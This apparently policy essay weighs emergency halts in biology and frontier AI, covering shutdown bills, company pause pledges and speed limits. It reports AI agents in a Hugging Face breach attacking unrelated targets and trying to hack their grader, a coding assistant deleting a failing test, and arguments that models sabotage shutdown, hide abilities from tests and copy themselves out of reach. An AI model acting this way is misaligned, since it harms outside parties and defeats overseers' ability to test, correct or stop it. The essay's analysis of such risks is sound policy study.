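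The US government stopped releasing new money for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make flu viruses, or the dangerous coronaviruses SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked other scientists to pause such work voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause would end once the government adopted a new policy on such research, after advice from the National Academies and a federal biosecurity board. That took more than three years. Two estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 40 million, so no calculation was going to end the pause sooner.

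In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review framework that required a panel to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal before the department funded it. Over the next year or so the department approved flu projects by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. Critics complained that it had not published the panel's reasoning or its members' names. A broader policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

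On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his science office had replaced the 2024 oversight policy, and to stop funding such work in countries such as China. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. In the order, he blamed the previous administration for weak oversight and gave no estimate of the risk. The science office had 120 days to write the new policy, but the deadline passed in early September 2025 without one, leaving the suspension open-ended.

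### Catching the right experiments

Each of these measures depended on a definition that was difficult to draft. "Gain of function" is an especially poor label because it describes a great deal of harmless biology in which a cell or microbe acquires a new ability.

| Measure | Research covered | Where the definition went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012 | H5N1 work likely to produce viruses more transmissible in mammals | Left out other dangerous viruses |
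| Funding pause, 2014 | Work reasonably expected to make flu, SARS or MERS more harmful or transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route | Caught efforts to give MERS to mice so that researchers could test vaccines |
| Review framework, 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably in people and to cause serious illness or death | So narrow that only a handful of projects went to review |
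| Executive order, 2025 | Work on any disease-causing agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and has one of seven effects, such as drug resistance or a wider host range | Caught research on tuberculosis |

NIH's funding halt mistakenly covered some MERS research because its definition did not distinguish between harm to mice and harm to people. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who want to test a vaccine in mice must first adapt the virus or the mouse. Adapting the virus makes it more harmful in a mammal, which was enough to meet the definition. NIH originally stopped funding 21 projects and later decided that ten of them should continue.

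In 2017 officials tried to fix this by judging research by its likely result in humans, and by excluding surveillance and vaccine development. The drawback was that somebody had to judge in advance whether a virus was likely to cause a pandemic. The funding agencies made the first judgement about their own grants, and they seldom found a pandemic likely.

The 2025 order, by contrast, is broad. It covers any infectious agent, and it applies to research that "achieves" a listed effect as well as research that seeks one. Tuberculosis scientists routinely study how the bacterium resists drugs, because resistance kills patients. In July 2025 NIH suspended dozens of projects, several of them on tuberculosis. The phrase about significant consequences for society was supposed to limit the order's scope, but a cautious official can apply it to almost any serious disease.

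Halting the work may still have been right, but these errors make a halt more harmful, partly because it also stops medical research that nobody meant to stop. An exemption procedure helps a good deal if it is quick.

### Mirror life before anyone can make it

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves. Cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium.

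In December 2024 the biologist Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to support work with that goal. Several of them, including Adamala, had previously been interested in making mirror cells.

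The danger they describe follows from how the immune system works:

1. To mount a full response, immune cells cut up a microbe's proteins and display the fragments to other immune cells.
2. The enzymes that do the cutting fit natural proteins, and mostly cannot cut mirror ones.
3. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in the body without provoking much of a response, and people, animals and plants could all be vulnerable for similar reasons.
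4. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also fail to infect or digest it, so it might spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

A mirror bacterium might survive on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, even though most of its food would have the wrong handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can already grow on such nutrients. Engineers might also give a mirror bacterium enzymes for digesting natural sugars. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They say they looked for good reasons to be reassured and found none.

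"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) judged that creating mirror bacteria was likely at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The paper still opposed creating them, partly because no laboratory had to close. The benefits also looked small, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell. And if a mirror bacterium escaped and thrived, it probably could not be contained.

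Scientists met to discuss the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Most of the debate since then has been about which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome (the machine that makes a cell's proteins) could produce mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. Prohibiting it would leave a wide safety margin but would also prevent useful chemistry. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that research on mirror molecules should not be stopped over a threat that is still so distant.

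### The three cases against the five tests

| | Recombinant DNA (1974) | Enhanced flu and similar viruses (2012–2025) | Mirror life (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | None named; the committee privately thought the risk small | None named in the measures themselves; outside estimates varied enormously | None named; catastrophe not ruled out |
| Severity | New infections, drug resistance or cancer, perhaps widespread | A pandemic that could kill millions | Lethal infections in people, animals and plants |
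| Time left | Almost none: groups were planning the experiments | None: the viruses existed | At least ten years |
| Evidence | A plausible mechanism, hardly any data | Ferret experiments and records of accidents | Well-understood mechanisms, indirect tests, no organism |
| Ordinary measures | No specific rules yet | Biosafety rules existed, but no review of whether the riskiest work was worth doing | Probably enough, if funders and governments start early |

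Biologists have not reserved their strongest responses for the most severe dangers. Mirror life could do the most harm, but it has so far met with the mildest measures. The difference is mainly due to how soon the dangerous work was expected. Berg's committee expected other groups to do the experiments within months, so asking for the hazards to be evaluated first would have been useless without also asking researchers to stop.

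Biologists also paused research in 1974 on strikingly little evidence. The earlier break-even arithmetic helps explain why. Deferring two types of experiment for seven months held back little research, so a low probability of harm was enough to justify it. The flu pauses lasted longer and held back more research, and people fought over them much harder.

### Why mirror life is not an emergency yet

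Ten years after the 2024 warning is December 2034, eight years after the end of 2026. If an ordinary law takes 6.6 years to apply, as the main duties of the EU's AI Act will have, the ratio of time needed to time left is about 0.83, so a law would be in time, though not by much. A decision by research funders could take a year, for a ratio of about 0.13. Judged by timing, this is early prevention rather than an emergency.

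Research on mirror life could become an emergency. If some advance cut the remaining time to four years, passing a law would take 1.65 times as long as the time left, although funders could still act in time. The estimate of a decade is also a judgement by people in the field, and the method that Cohen and Boyer developed in 1973 made an entire class of experiments easy much sooner than biologists had expected. Governments therefore need a trigger for checking the estimate again, such as the first working mirror ribosome or the first ordinary cell built entirely from non-living parts.

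Adamala and colleagues reverse the burden of proof, much as the strong precautionary principle does. This is tolerable here because the prohibited goal is very narrow and giving it up would sacrifice little. Suppose that abandoning it would lose a billion dollars' worth of knowledge and halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. At the usual value per life, the prohibition would be justified if that chance were above about 1 in 40 million. The figures for cost and effectiveness are invented, and any danger with stakes this high can produce a similar threshold. Mirror life differs from an arbitrary catastrophe scenario because immunologists have checked the mechanism.

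It is hard to know when to lift the prohibition on making mirror bacteria, because evidence that one would be harmless is hard to get without making one. Researchers can get some evidence by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules and by testing how ordinary bacteria grow on achiral nutrients, which are identical to their mirror images. If the results were reassuring, the case for the prohibition would weaken. Otherwise it could last indefinitely, though that matters less than it would for a halt that kept people from doing their jobs.

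### Few laboratories and few funders

Everybody obeyed the 1974 moratorium partly because the field was small. Its leading figures knew each other, many had signed the letter calling for it, and most depended on one agency for money. The 2012 pause needed 39 signatures, and the 2014 pause applied to only 21 NIH projects. Mirror life research requires large investments, so funders can block it as long as no rich company or government wants to pay for it.

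A funder can stop research without suspending anybody's rights, since nobody is entitled to a grant. This made these halts much easier to impose than compulsory ones would have been. Their main weakness is that they bind only the research the funder pays for. The 2014 pause was voluntary for anyone with other sources of money, and the 2025 order had to call for a separate strategy on research without federal funding. Companies voluntarily followed the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, but there was little private research to restrain in 1976.

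People still disagree about whether scientists should run this process themselves. An essay on Asilomar's 50th anniversary, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that self-regulation secured scientists' autonomy for a time but eventually bred distrust. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, also thought the effort to head off government regulation looked self-serving. By contrast, Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, thinks the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work and made a sacrifice. But he doubted that the model would succeed again in disputes shaped by money or by religious and ethical conflict. He points out that in the 1970s the scientists settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form.

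## Whether AI research is an emergency

Most of the biologists depended on public funders, but frontier AI companies fund their own research and compete fiercely, so only the companies themselves or a government able to compel them could halt it.

Someone who calls AI an emergency may mean that a particular model has become dangerous, or that the whole field is advancing too fast for anyone to control. By December 2026, US lawmakers had drafted fairly detailed measures for dangerous models, but they were much further from agreeing on how to slow the field.

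### Companies' own triggers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if it could create new routes to such harm. OpenAI said it would not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and would halt development at Critical until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough.

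OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement concern speed as well as ability. A model can count as Critical by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Unlike most triggers, this one measures the pace of research, but only inside OpenAI.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. The policy required the company to strengthen security and safeguards against misuse as its models became more capable, and the company pledged to pause training if it could not do so in time. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

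There is a decent argument for dropping the pledge, since the danger may hardly shrink if the most careful company stops and the others carry on. But a company without much of a lead is also the most tempted to cut corners, so Anthropic dropped the pledge in the situation where it would have been most useful.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since slowed down. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause put the company at a real disadvantage to competitors. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company says it used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Dario Amodei,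 its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay.

These pauses show that a company can stop some of its own work quickly when its managers want to. They are weaker evidence that published thresholds restrain anyone, because the same managers decide when a pause begins and ends. They also do not bind competitors, and OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

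### Powers to shut down a model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, which led to both going offline even though the government had no power designed for taking models offline. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. As Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains, the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

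LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to using legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

The most fully drafted remedy is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down.

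The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
2. unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does at least 100 million dollars of economic damage;
3. concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
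4. a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill lets the Secretary act only after an incident has occurred, but the incident need not be severe. If evaluators found that a model could reliably teach novices to make a deadly pathogen, the Secretary could not order anything until an incident occurred. Yet a coding assistant that deleted a test it could not pass would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, which meets the definition even if no one is harmed. The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over something so trivial.

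The bill mentions "credible risk" only in a passage about gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, that the Secretary should consider requiring companies to have ready. The bill does not let the Secretary order those measures because of a risk alone.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If five days passed without a decision, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of 20 million dollars a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for lifting one, which is a strange omission in an emergency measure. Britain's emergency regulations, by comparison, expire after 30 days.

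Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A panel of experts recommended a similar power in California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and CalMatters explains that they would do so if a company refused to contain a system that had gone awry. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the present 15 days. For an imminent threat, the limit is already 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The panel also wants the state to be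 able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input.

A third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Unlike H.R. 9917, her wording would let officials act before an incident.

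| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred outside testing | An emergency that a company refuses to contain | A serious and immediate danger |
| Evidence | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard of proof | No standard in the governor's summary | No standard in the sponsors' announcement |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials | Federal government |
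| Review | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court | Not specified in the summary | Due process, without details in the announcement |
| Ending | No date or condition | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the announcement |
| Power over the whole field | None | A cap on recursive self-improvement | None announced |

Congress could also undercut California. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. A state with the power to order a shutdown might learn of an emergency too late if it could not require reports. Lieu opposes federal rules that would prevent stricter state ones, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe their rules as a minimum.

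China has put AI into its general system for handling emergencies. Its national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI risks along with others such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In April of that year, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Chinese law generally sorts emergencies into four grades by severity, and more senior officials take charge of the worse ones. This is roughly what Sorell meant by "domesticating" emergencies, and it should save time when an incident occurs. But it is a method for handling events, and officials could not use it alone to decide when a line of AI research should stop.

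### H.R. 9917 and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model the company had not released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities internally and had told them to look for complex ways to break into systems.

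In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the behavior that most worried him: the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

The bill would probably cover OpenAI. Both models very likely cost enough to qualify, and OpenAI sells access to others. The bill is less certain to cover its unreleased model, because nobody outside the company could use it. Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. A government lawyer could answer that an AI system qualifies by its computing cost alone, and that the requirement to offer such systems to outsiders applies only to the company.

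The breach falls far short of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It fits loss of control better, because OpenAI intended the agents to hack something, but not Hugging Face or the grader.

Under the bill, a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its flaws, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the red-teaming ended when the agents left that environment, since Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to take part. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that its test was still running. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

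The exemption has a good purpose. Companies deliberately provoke their models to misbehave, and they would have a reason to stop if every success counted as an incident. Congress could keep this benefit by exempting only misbehavior that stays inside the test environment, so that an attack on an outsider's computers would count however it began. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so the sponsors may not have had such a case in mind.

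Even with that change, an order would almost certainly have come after the attack on Hugging Face, because a company has 15 days to report a covered incident and the Secretary must then consult other officials. The order would still be worthwhile if it prevented a second attack by the same models.

### The case for halting the field

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than a shutdown power. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Common Dreams, 2026). It would suspend the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place and permanently ban superintelligence, which TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026) describes as AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or that could endanger humanity. A company that violated the law could be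 broken up, and its executives could face decades in prison. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

When he declared AI a national emergency on 2 December, he allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but argued that Congress should take them seriously and act before finding out. With this precautionary argument, he does not have to defend a probability of disaster. But it has the usual weakness of the strong precautionary principle, because a halt has dangers of its own.

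David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said in an interview for Vennavally-Rao's *‘State of emergency’* (2026) that humanity would more likely than not permanently lose control of its future to AI within five years unless it changed course. He said extinction would then be a matter of time. He wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development.

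Krueger gives two main reasons for urgency. He thinks safety tests basically do not work, and will get worse as models improve, because a capable model can recognise what its examiners want and hide its abilities. He also thinks mistakes will soon become irreversible. People can still unplug a rogue system today, but if one copied itself across many computers, they would not know which to switch off. If both claims are right, the last chance to prevent a catastrophe could pass without anyone noticing.

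But the claim about testing creates a problem for his proposed moratorium, which needs an exit condition. The obvious condition is evidence that more capable models would be safe. If models can fool every test, it is hard to see what could provide that evidence. A supporter could answer that researchers might learn to read a model's intentions directly from its internal workings. That would at least give the moratorium a goal, though nobody knows how long it would take to reach.

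Governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the most detailed plan for a halt, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train any model at $10^{24}$ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. The coalition would track AI chips to enforce the cap. Because better methods let people do more with the same computing power, the agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

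This plan suits a research field better than a ban on superintelligence in one country, because it covers more than one route to the danger and anticipates cheating. It is also very intrusive, since inspectors would have to watch chips and researchers around the world. The plan acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. If the shortest forecasts are right, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would come too late.

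### Slowing down without stopping

Many people at frontier AI companies want a way to slow down without committing to a halt. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI progress.

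The signatories asked for the means of slowing down to be built, but did not ask anyone to slow down. In terms of the climate scientists' formula, they want to shorten the reaction time before knowing whether the danger is real. This is hard to object to, except that a government might misuse the tools. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that the effort would have to be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

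Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. Current models, in his view, are good enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

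He proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where current law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

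In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He objected that people usually talk about AI risk as if it were a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, when the chance depends on how carefully developers work. He is right that the risk is not fixed, but the public still has to decide whether to let companies proceed given the risk that remains after the precautions they will actually take.

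Under the speed limit, a company that finished a frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build more capable successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei says it may lengthen.

Suppose AI became so good at research that each model could design and train its successor almost instantly. A rule requiring a 90-day wait for each generation would allow at most about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. Any wait would stop an immediate runaway, but 26 generations a year would leave people very little time to examine each one.

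The rule also has gaps. It limits how often a new model can help build the next, but not how much each model improves on the last, and the company could keep working with its older models in the meantime. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit organisation CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the plan but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He says that the only federal bill the company has supported did none of what the plan proposes.

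OpenAI proposed its own limits on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It wants evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control a system they couldn't understand, even if it shared human values. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI thinks the main requirement should be that people can monitor the model.

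To measure intelligence, it suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Lower perplexity is better.

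Perplexity is useful for comparing models on the same text, but it is an odd way to set a limit relative to people. Predicting the next word is not a job people do, and a human score would be little help in judging whether people could control the model. Extra training and better tools can also make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions. OpenAI gives no figure for the limit and names no body to enforce it. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

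OpenAI and Sanders agree that people should not build AI they cannot control, and both want companies to meet safety requirements before continuing. OpenAI would raise the limit as safety techniques improved, while Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently.

### The case against an emergency

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, replied to Sanders that calling AI an emergency could do harm even if it invoked no legal power. It might discourage more careful debate about particular risks, and people might no longer listen if a real AI emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack, occurred later.

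It is reasonable to worry that warning too early will make later warnings less credible, and climate campaigners have faced the same problem. But this worry depends partly on Sanders being wrong about how near the danger is. If it is as near as he fears, staying quiet now to preserve credibility would be a poor strategy.

The Cato Institute also points to earlier alarms about thinking machines in the 1950s, computer failures at the turn of the millennium, and public access in 2019 to GPT-2, a language model that now seems basic. GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, though the caution did little harm because OpenAI released the full model within a year. The millennium bug is a less convincing example. Programmers spent years and a lot of money fixing it beforehand, so the lack of a disaster does not show that the warnings were wrong.

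Its argument about benefits is stronger. AI already helps people respond to natural disasters, spot hazards at work and find cooling towers that may contain the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Requiring approval before companies can innovate would prevent some of the best outcomes along with the worst. But these benefits come from existing systems, which several proposals for a halt would leave running. The loss would be in future medicines and growth, and it could be much larger than the loss of current benefits but is harder to estimate.

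Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more fundamental objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganise their work around them. This reorganisation is the slowest stage, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because managers and regulators will not hand over control before a system has proved reliable. Electric motors took some 40 years to transform American factories, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

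On this view, people will have time to correct mistakes and will keep control partly by choosing how much power to give AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, through measures such as better cyberdefences that limit the harm from many kinds of failure. They think drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse, for example by concentrating AI in a few hands.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for dangers that depend on widespread adoption, such as banks relying on a faulty model. It is weaker for recursive self-improvement, because AI companies can adopt their own models the day they finish training them. AI agents can also harm organizations that haven't adopted them, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that turning such abilities into power over the world would be slow, since even a system that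 is brilliant at research would need factories, money and the cooperation of many people.

The other common objection concerns rival states. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is one of his main reasons for rejecting a pause. Opponents of Sanders's bill fear that an American ban would let countries without a ban take the lead.

How much this objection matters depends on how long the halt would last and how far behind the rivals are. If China's best developer were a year behind, a six-month American halt would halve the lead, whereas a three-year halt would put China two years ahead. The objection therefore applies mainly to long halts imposed by a single country. Krueger and the researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoid it by proposing international halts, but these require an agreement that governments may never reach.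 The United States and China have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though that is much easier to agree on than a halt.

### Where the sides disagree

| | For a halt | For a slower pace | Against calling it an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | More likely than not within five years (Krueger); no figure (Sanders) | Serious, but developers could make it very small (Amodei) | Unproven, and similar fears have been wrong before |
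| Severity | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Much the same, with huge cyberattacks sooner | Real emergencies are possible, such as a widespread cyberattack |
| Time left | A very short window | Perhaps 6 to 12 months before a swarm could do enormous damage | Probably decades for AI to transform society |
| Evidence | Expert warnings and unreliable tests | Recent breaches and faster progress inside companies | Slow adoption of past technologies, and visible benefits |
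| Ordinary measures enough? | No | Yes, if new laws and voluntary action come quickly | Yes, with planning for real emergencies |

The probability that AI causes human extinction may not be the most important disagreement, though it seems the most obvious. At the usual value per life, extinction would be a loss of about 83,000 trillion dollars. If a halt would avert a hundredth of the risk, someone who put the chance of extinction at 50% should value the halt at up to 415 trillion dollars, more than three years of the world's output, while someone who put it at 0.1% should still value it at up to 830 billion. That difference could decide whether they support an expensive global halt, but both might support a pause of a few months.

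They would both oppose a halt if they expected it to make extinction more likely, for instance by putting a more reckless developer in the lead. So a person can fear AI as much as Krueger does and still reject one.

The other important disagreement is about time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act. By his own figures, a dangerous swarm could appear in 6 to 12 months, so ordinary legislation will probably miss the first danger he describes. He proposes that companies act voluntarily in the meantime. Voluntary action is fast, but it binds only the companies that agree to it, and Anthropic's own waiting period is at most a quarter of what he recommends for everyone.

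Amodei and Krueger also disagree about what researchers can learn from current models. Keeping these models and slowing their successors makes sense if studying them will soon show how to build safe ones, but it only postpones the problem if models will mostly learn to deceive the people testing them. Amodei's embedded evaluators partly meet Krueger's objection, because they can inspect the whole training process as well as a model's test answers. Other researchers could study whether such evaluators could catch a deceptive model, and the answer should change minds on both sides.

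Narayanan and Kapoor could change their minds too if AI greatly sped up AI research without a slow process of adoption. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is some evidence of this. The estimate covers only one company, though, and faster research there does not show that AI will soon acquire power outside it.

### What a shutdown order leaves running

A power to shut down a dangerous model is based on the assumption that the danger comes from that model. If the problem is the pace of the field, there may be no single model causing it.

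Suppose companies produce a new generation of AI every four months, and safety researchers need six months to learn how to monitor each one. After three years, the companies will have produced nine generations, but the researchers will understand only six. This gap can form even if none of the nine ever causes an incident. Shutting one down would give the researchers one fewer to study, but the gap would then grow again.

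A mandatory waiting period could give researchers time to understand each generation of AI before the next arrives. In an invented example, nine generations would arrive over three years without a rule. If a 60-day wait delayed each one by the full 60 days, a new generation would arrive about every six months and the researchers could keep up. With a 14-day wait, about eight would still arrive, including two that nobody understood. Companies might find ways to use the waiting time, but the example shows how a measure can look strict and still be too weak.

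Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who criticize Amodei's plan, argue that regulating one model at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams reports that they fear companies would continue dangerous work with a regulator's approval. A regulator could also approve each model because it was only slightly more capable than the last.

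H.R. 9917 could also miss some of the most worrying work. A company that kept its models to itself and used them only to build better ones would have no outside customers, so the bill would not cover it, however fast it was advancing. The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security change the definitions by rule, and directs the Secretary to consider the need to cover work that could advance AI capabilities in national security. Even with new definitions, an order would still require an incident.

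Even an order against the right company might do little to slow the pace of AI research. Its staff would still know how they built the model and could start on another, and its competitors could continue as before. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would address this more directly because it would limit an activity instead of a product. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and nobody could enforce a cap without that information. The cap would apply only to companies within California's jurisdiction, though many of the largest are based there.

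Even with limits on the whole field, officials would still need a shutdown power. A waiting period would not stop agents already loose on the internet, so officials would need someone they could order to switch those agents off that day.

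## What emergency status changes in research priorities and norms

Emergency status for a research field changes the rules for everyone who works in it, whereas a shutdown order stops one model. Scientists may have to prove that their work is safe before they start. Funders move money and staff to work on the danger, and laboratories withhold results. Competitors may get permission to slow down together. Officials decide faster and consult fewer people.

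The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent evidence of how an emergency changes science. It is an imperfect guide to halting a field, because governments wanted Covid-19 research to go faster.

### Who has to prove what

Normally a scientist may do an experiment unless a rule forbids it, and anyone who wants such a rule has to show that the experiment is dangerous. Emergency status can reverse this, so the scientist has to show that the experiment is safe. The reversal matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose regulators examine 100 projects, find 60 clearly safe and 2 clearly dangerous, and cannot tell about the other 38. Then 98 projects go ahead under the normal rule, but only 60 under the emergency rule. The emergency rule sacrifices the value of the harmless projects among the 38, which may be nearly all of them.

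*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggests a narrow reversal of the burden of proof for AI companies that want to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model. If a model poses a credible risk to national security, the government could demand a safety case, an argument that the risk is below an acceptable level. The reversal is easier to defend here than for most research, because publishing weights is irreversible. A small developer with a harmless model might not be able to afford a safety case, but the rule would apply only to a few models, such as those trained with a great deal of computing power.

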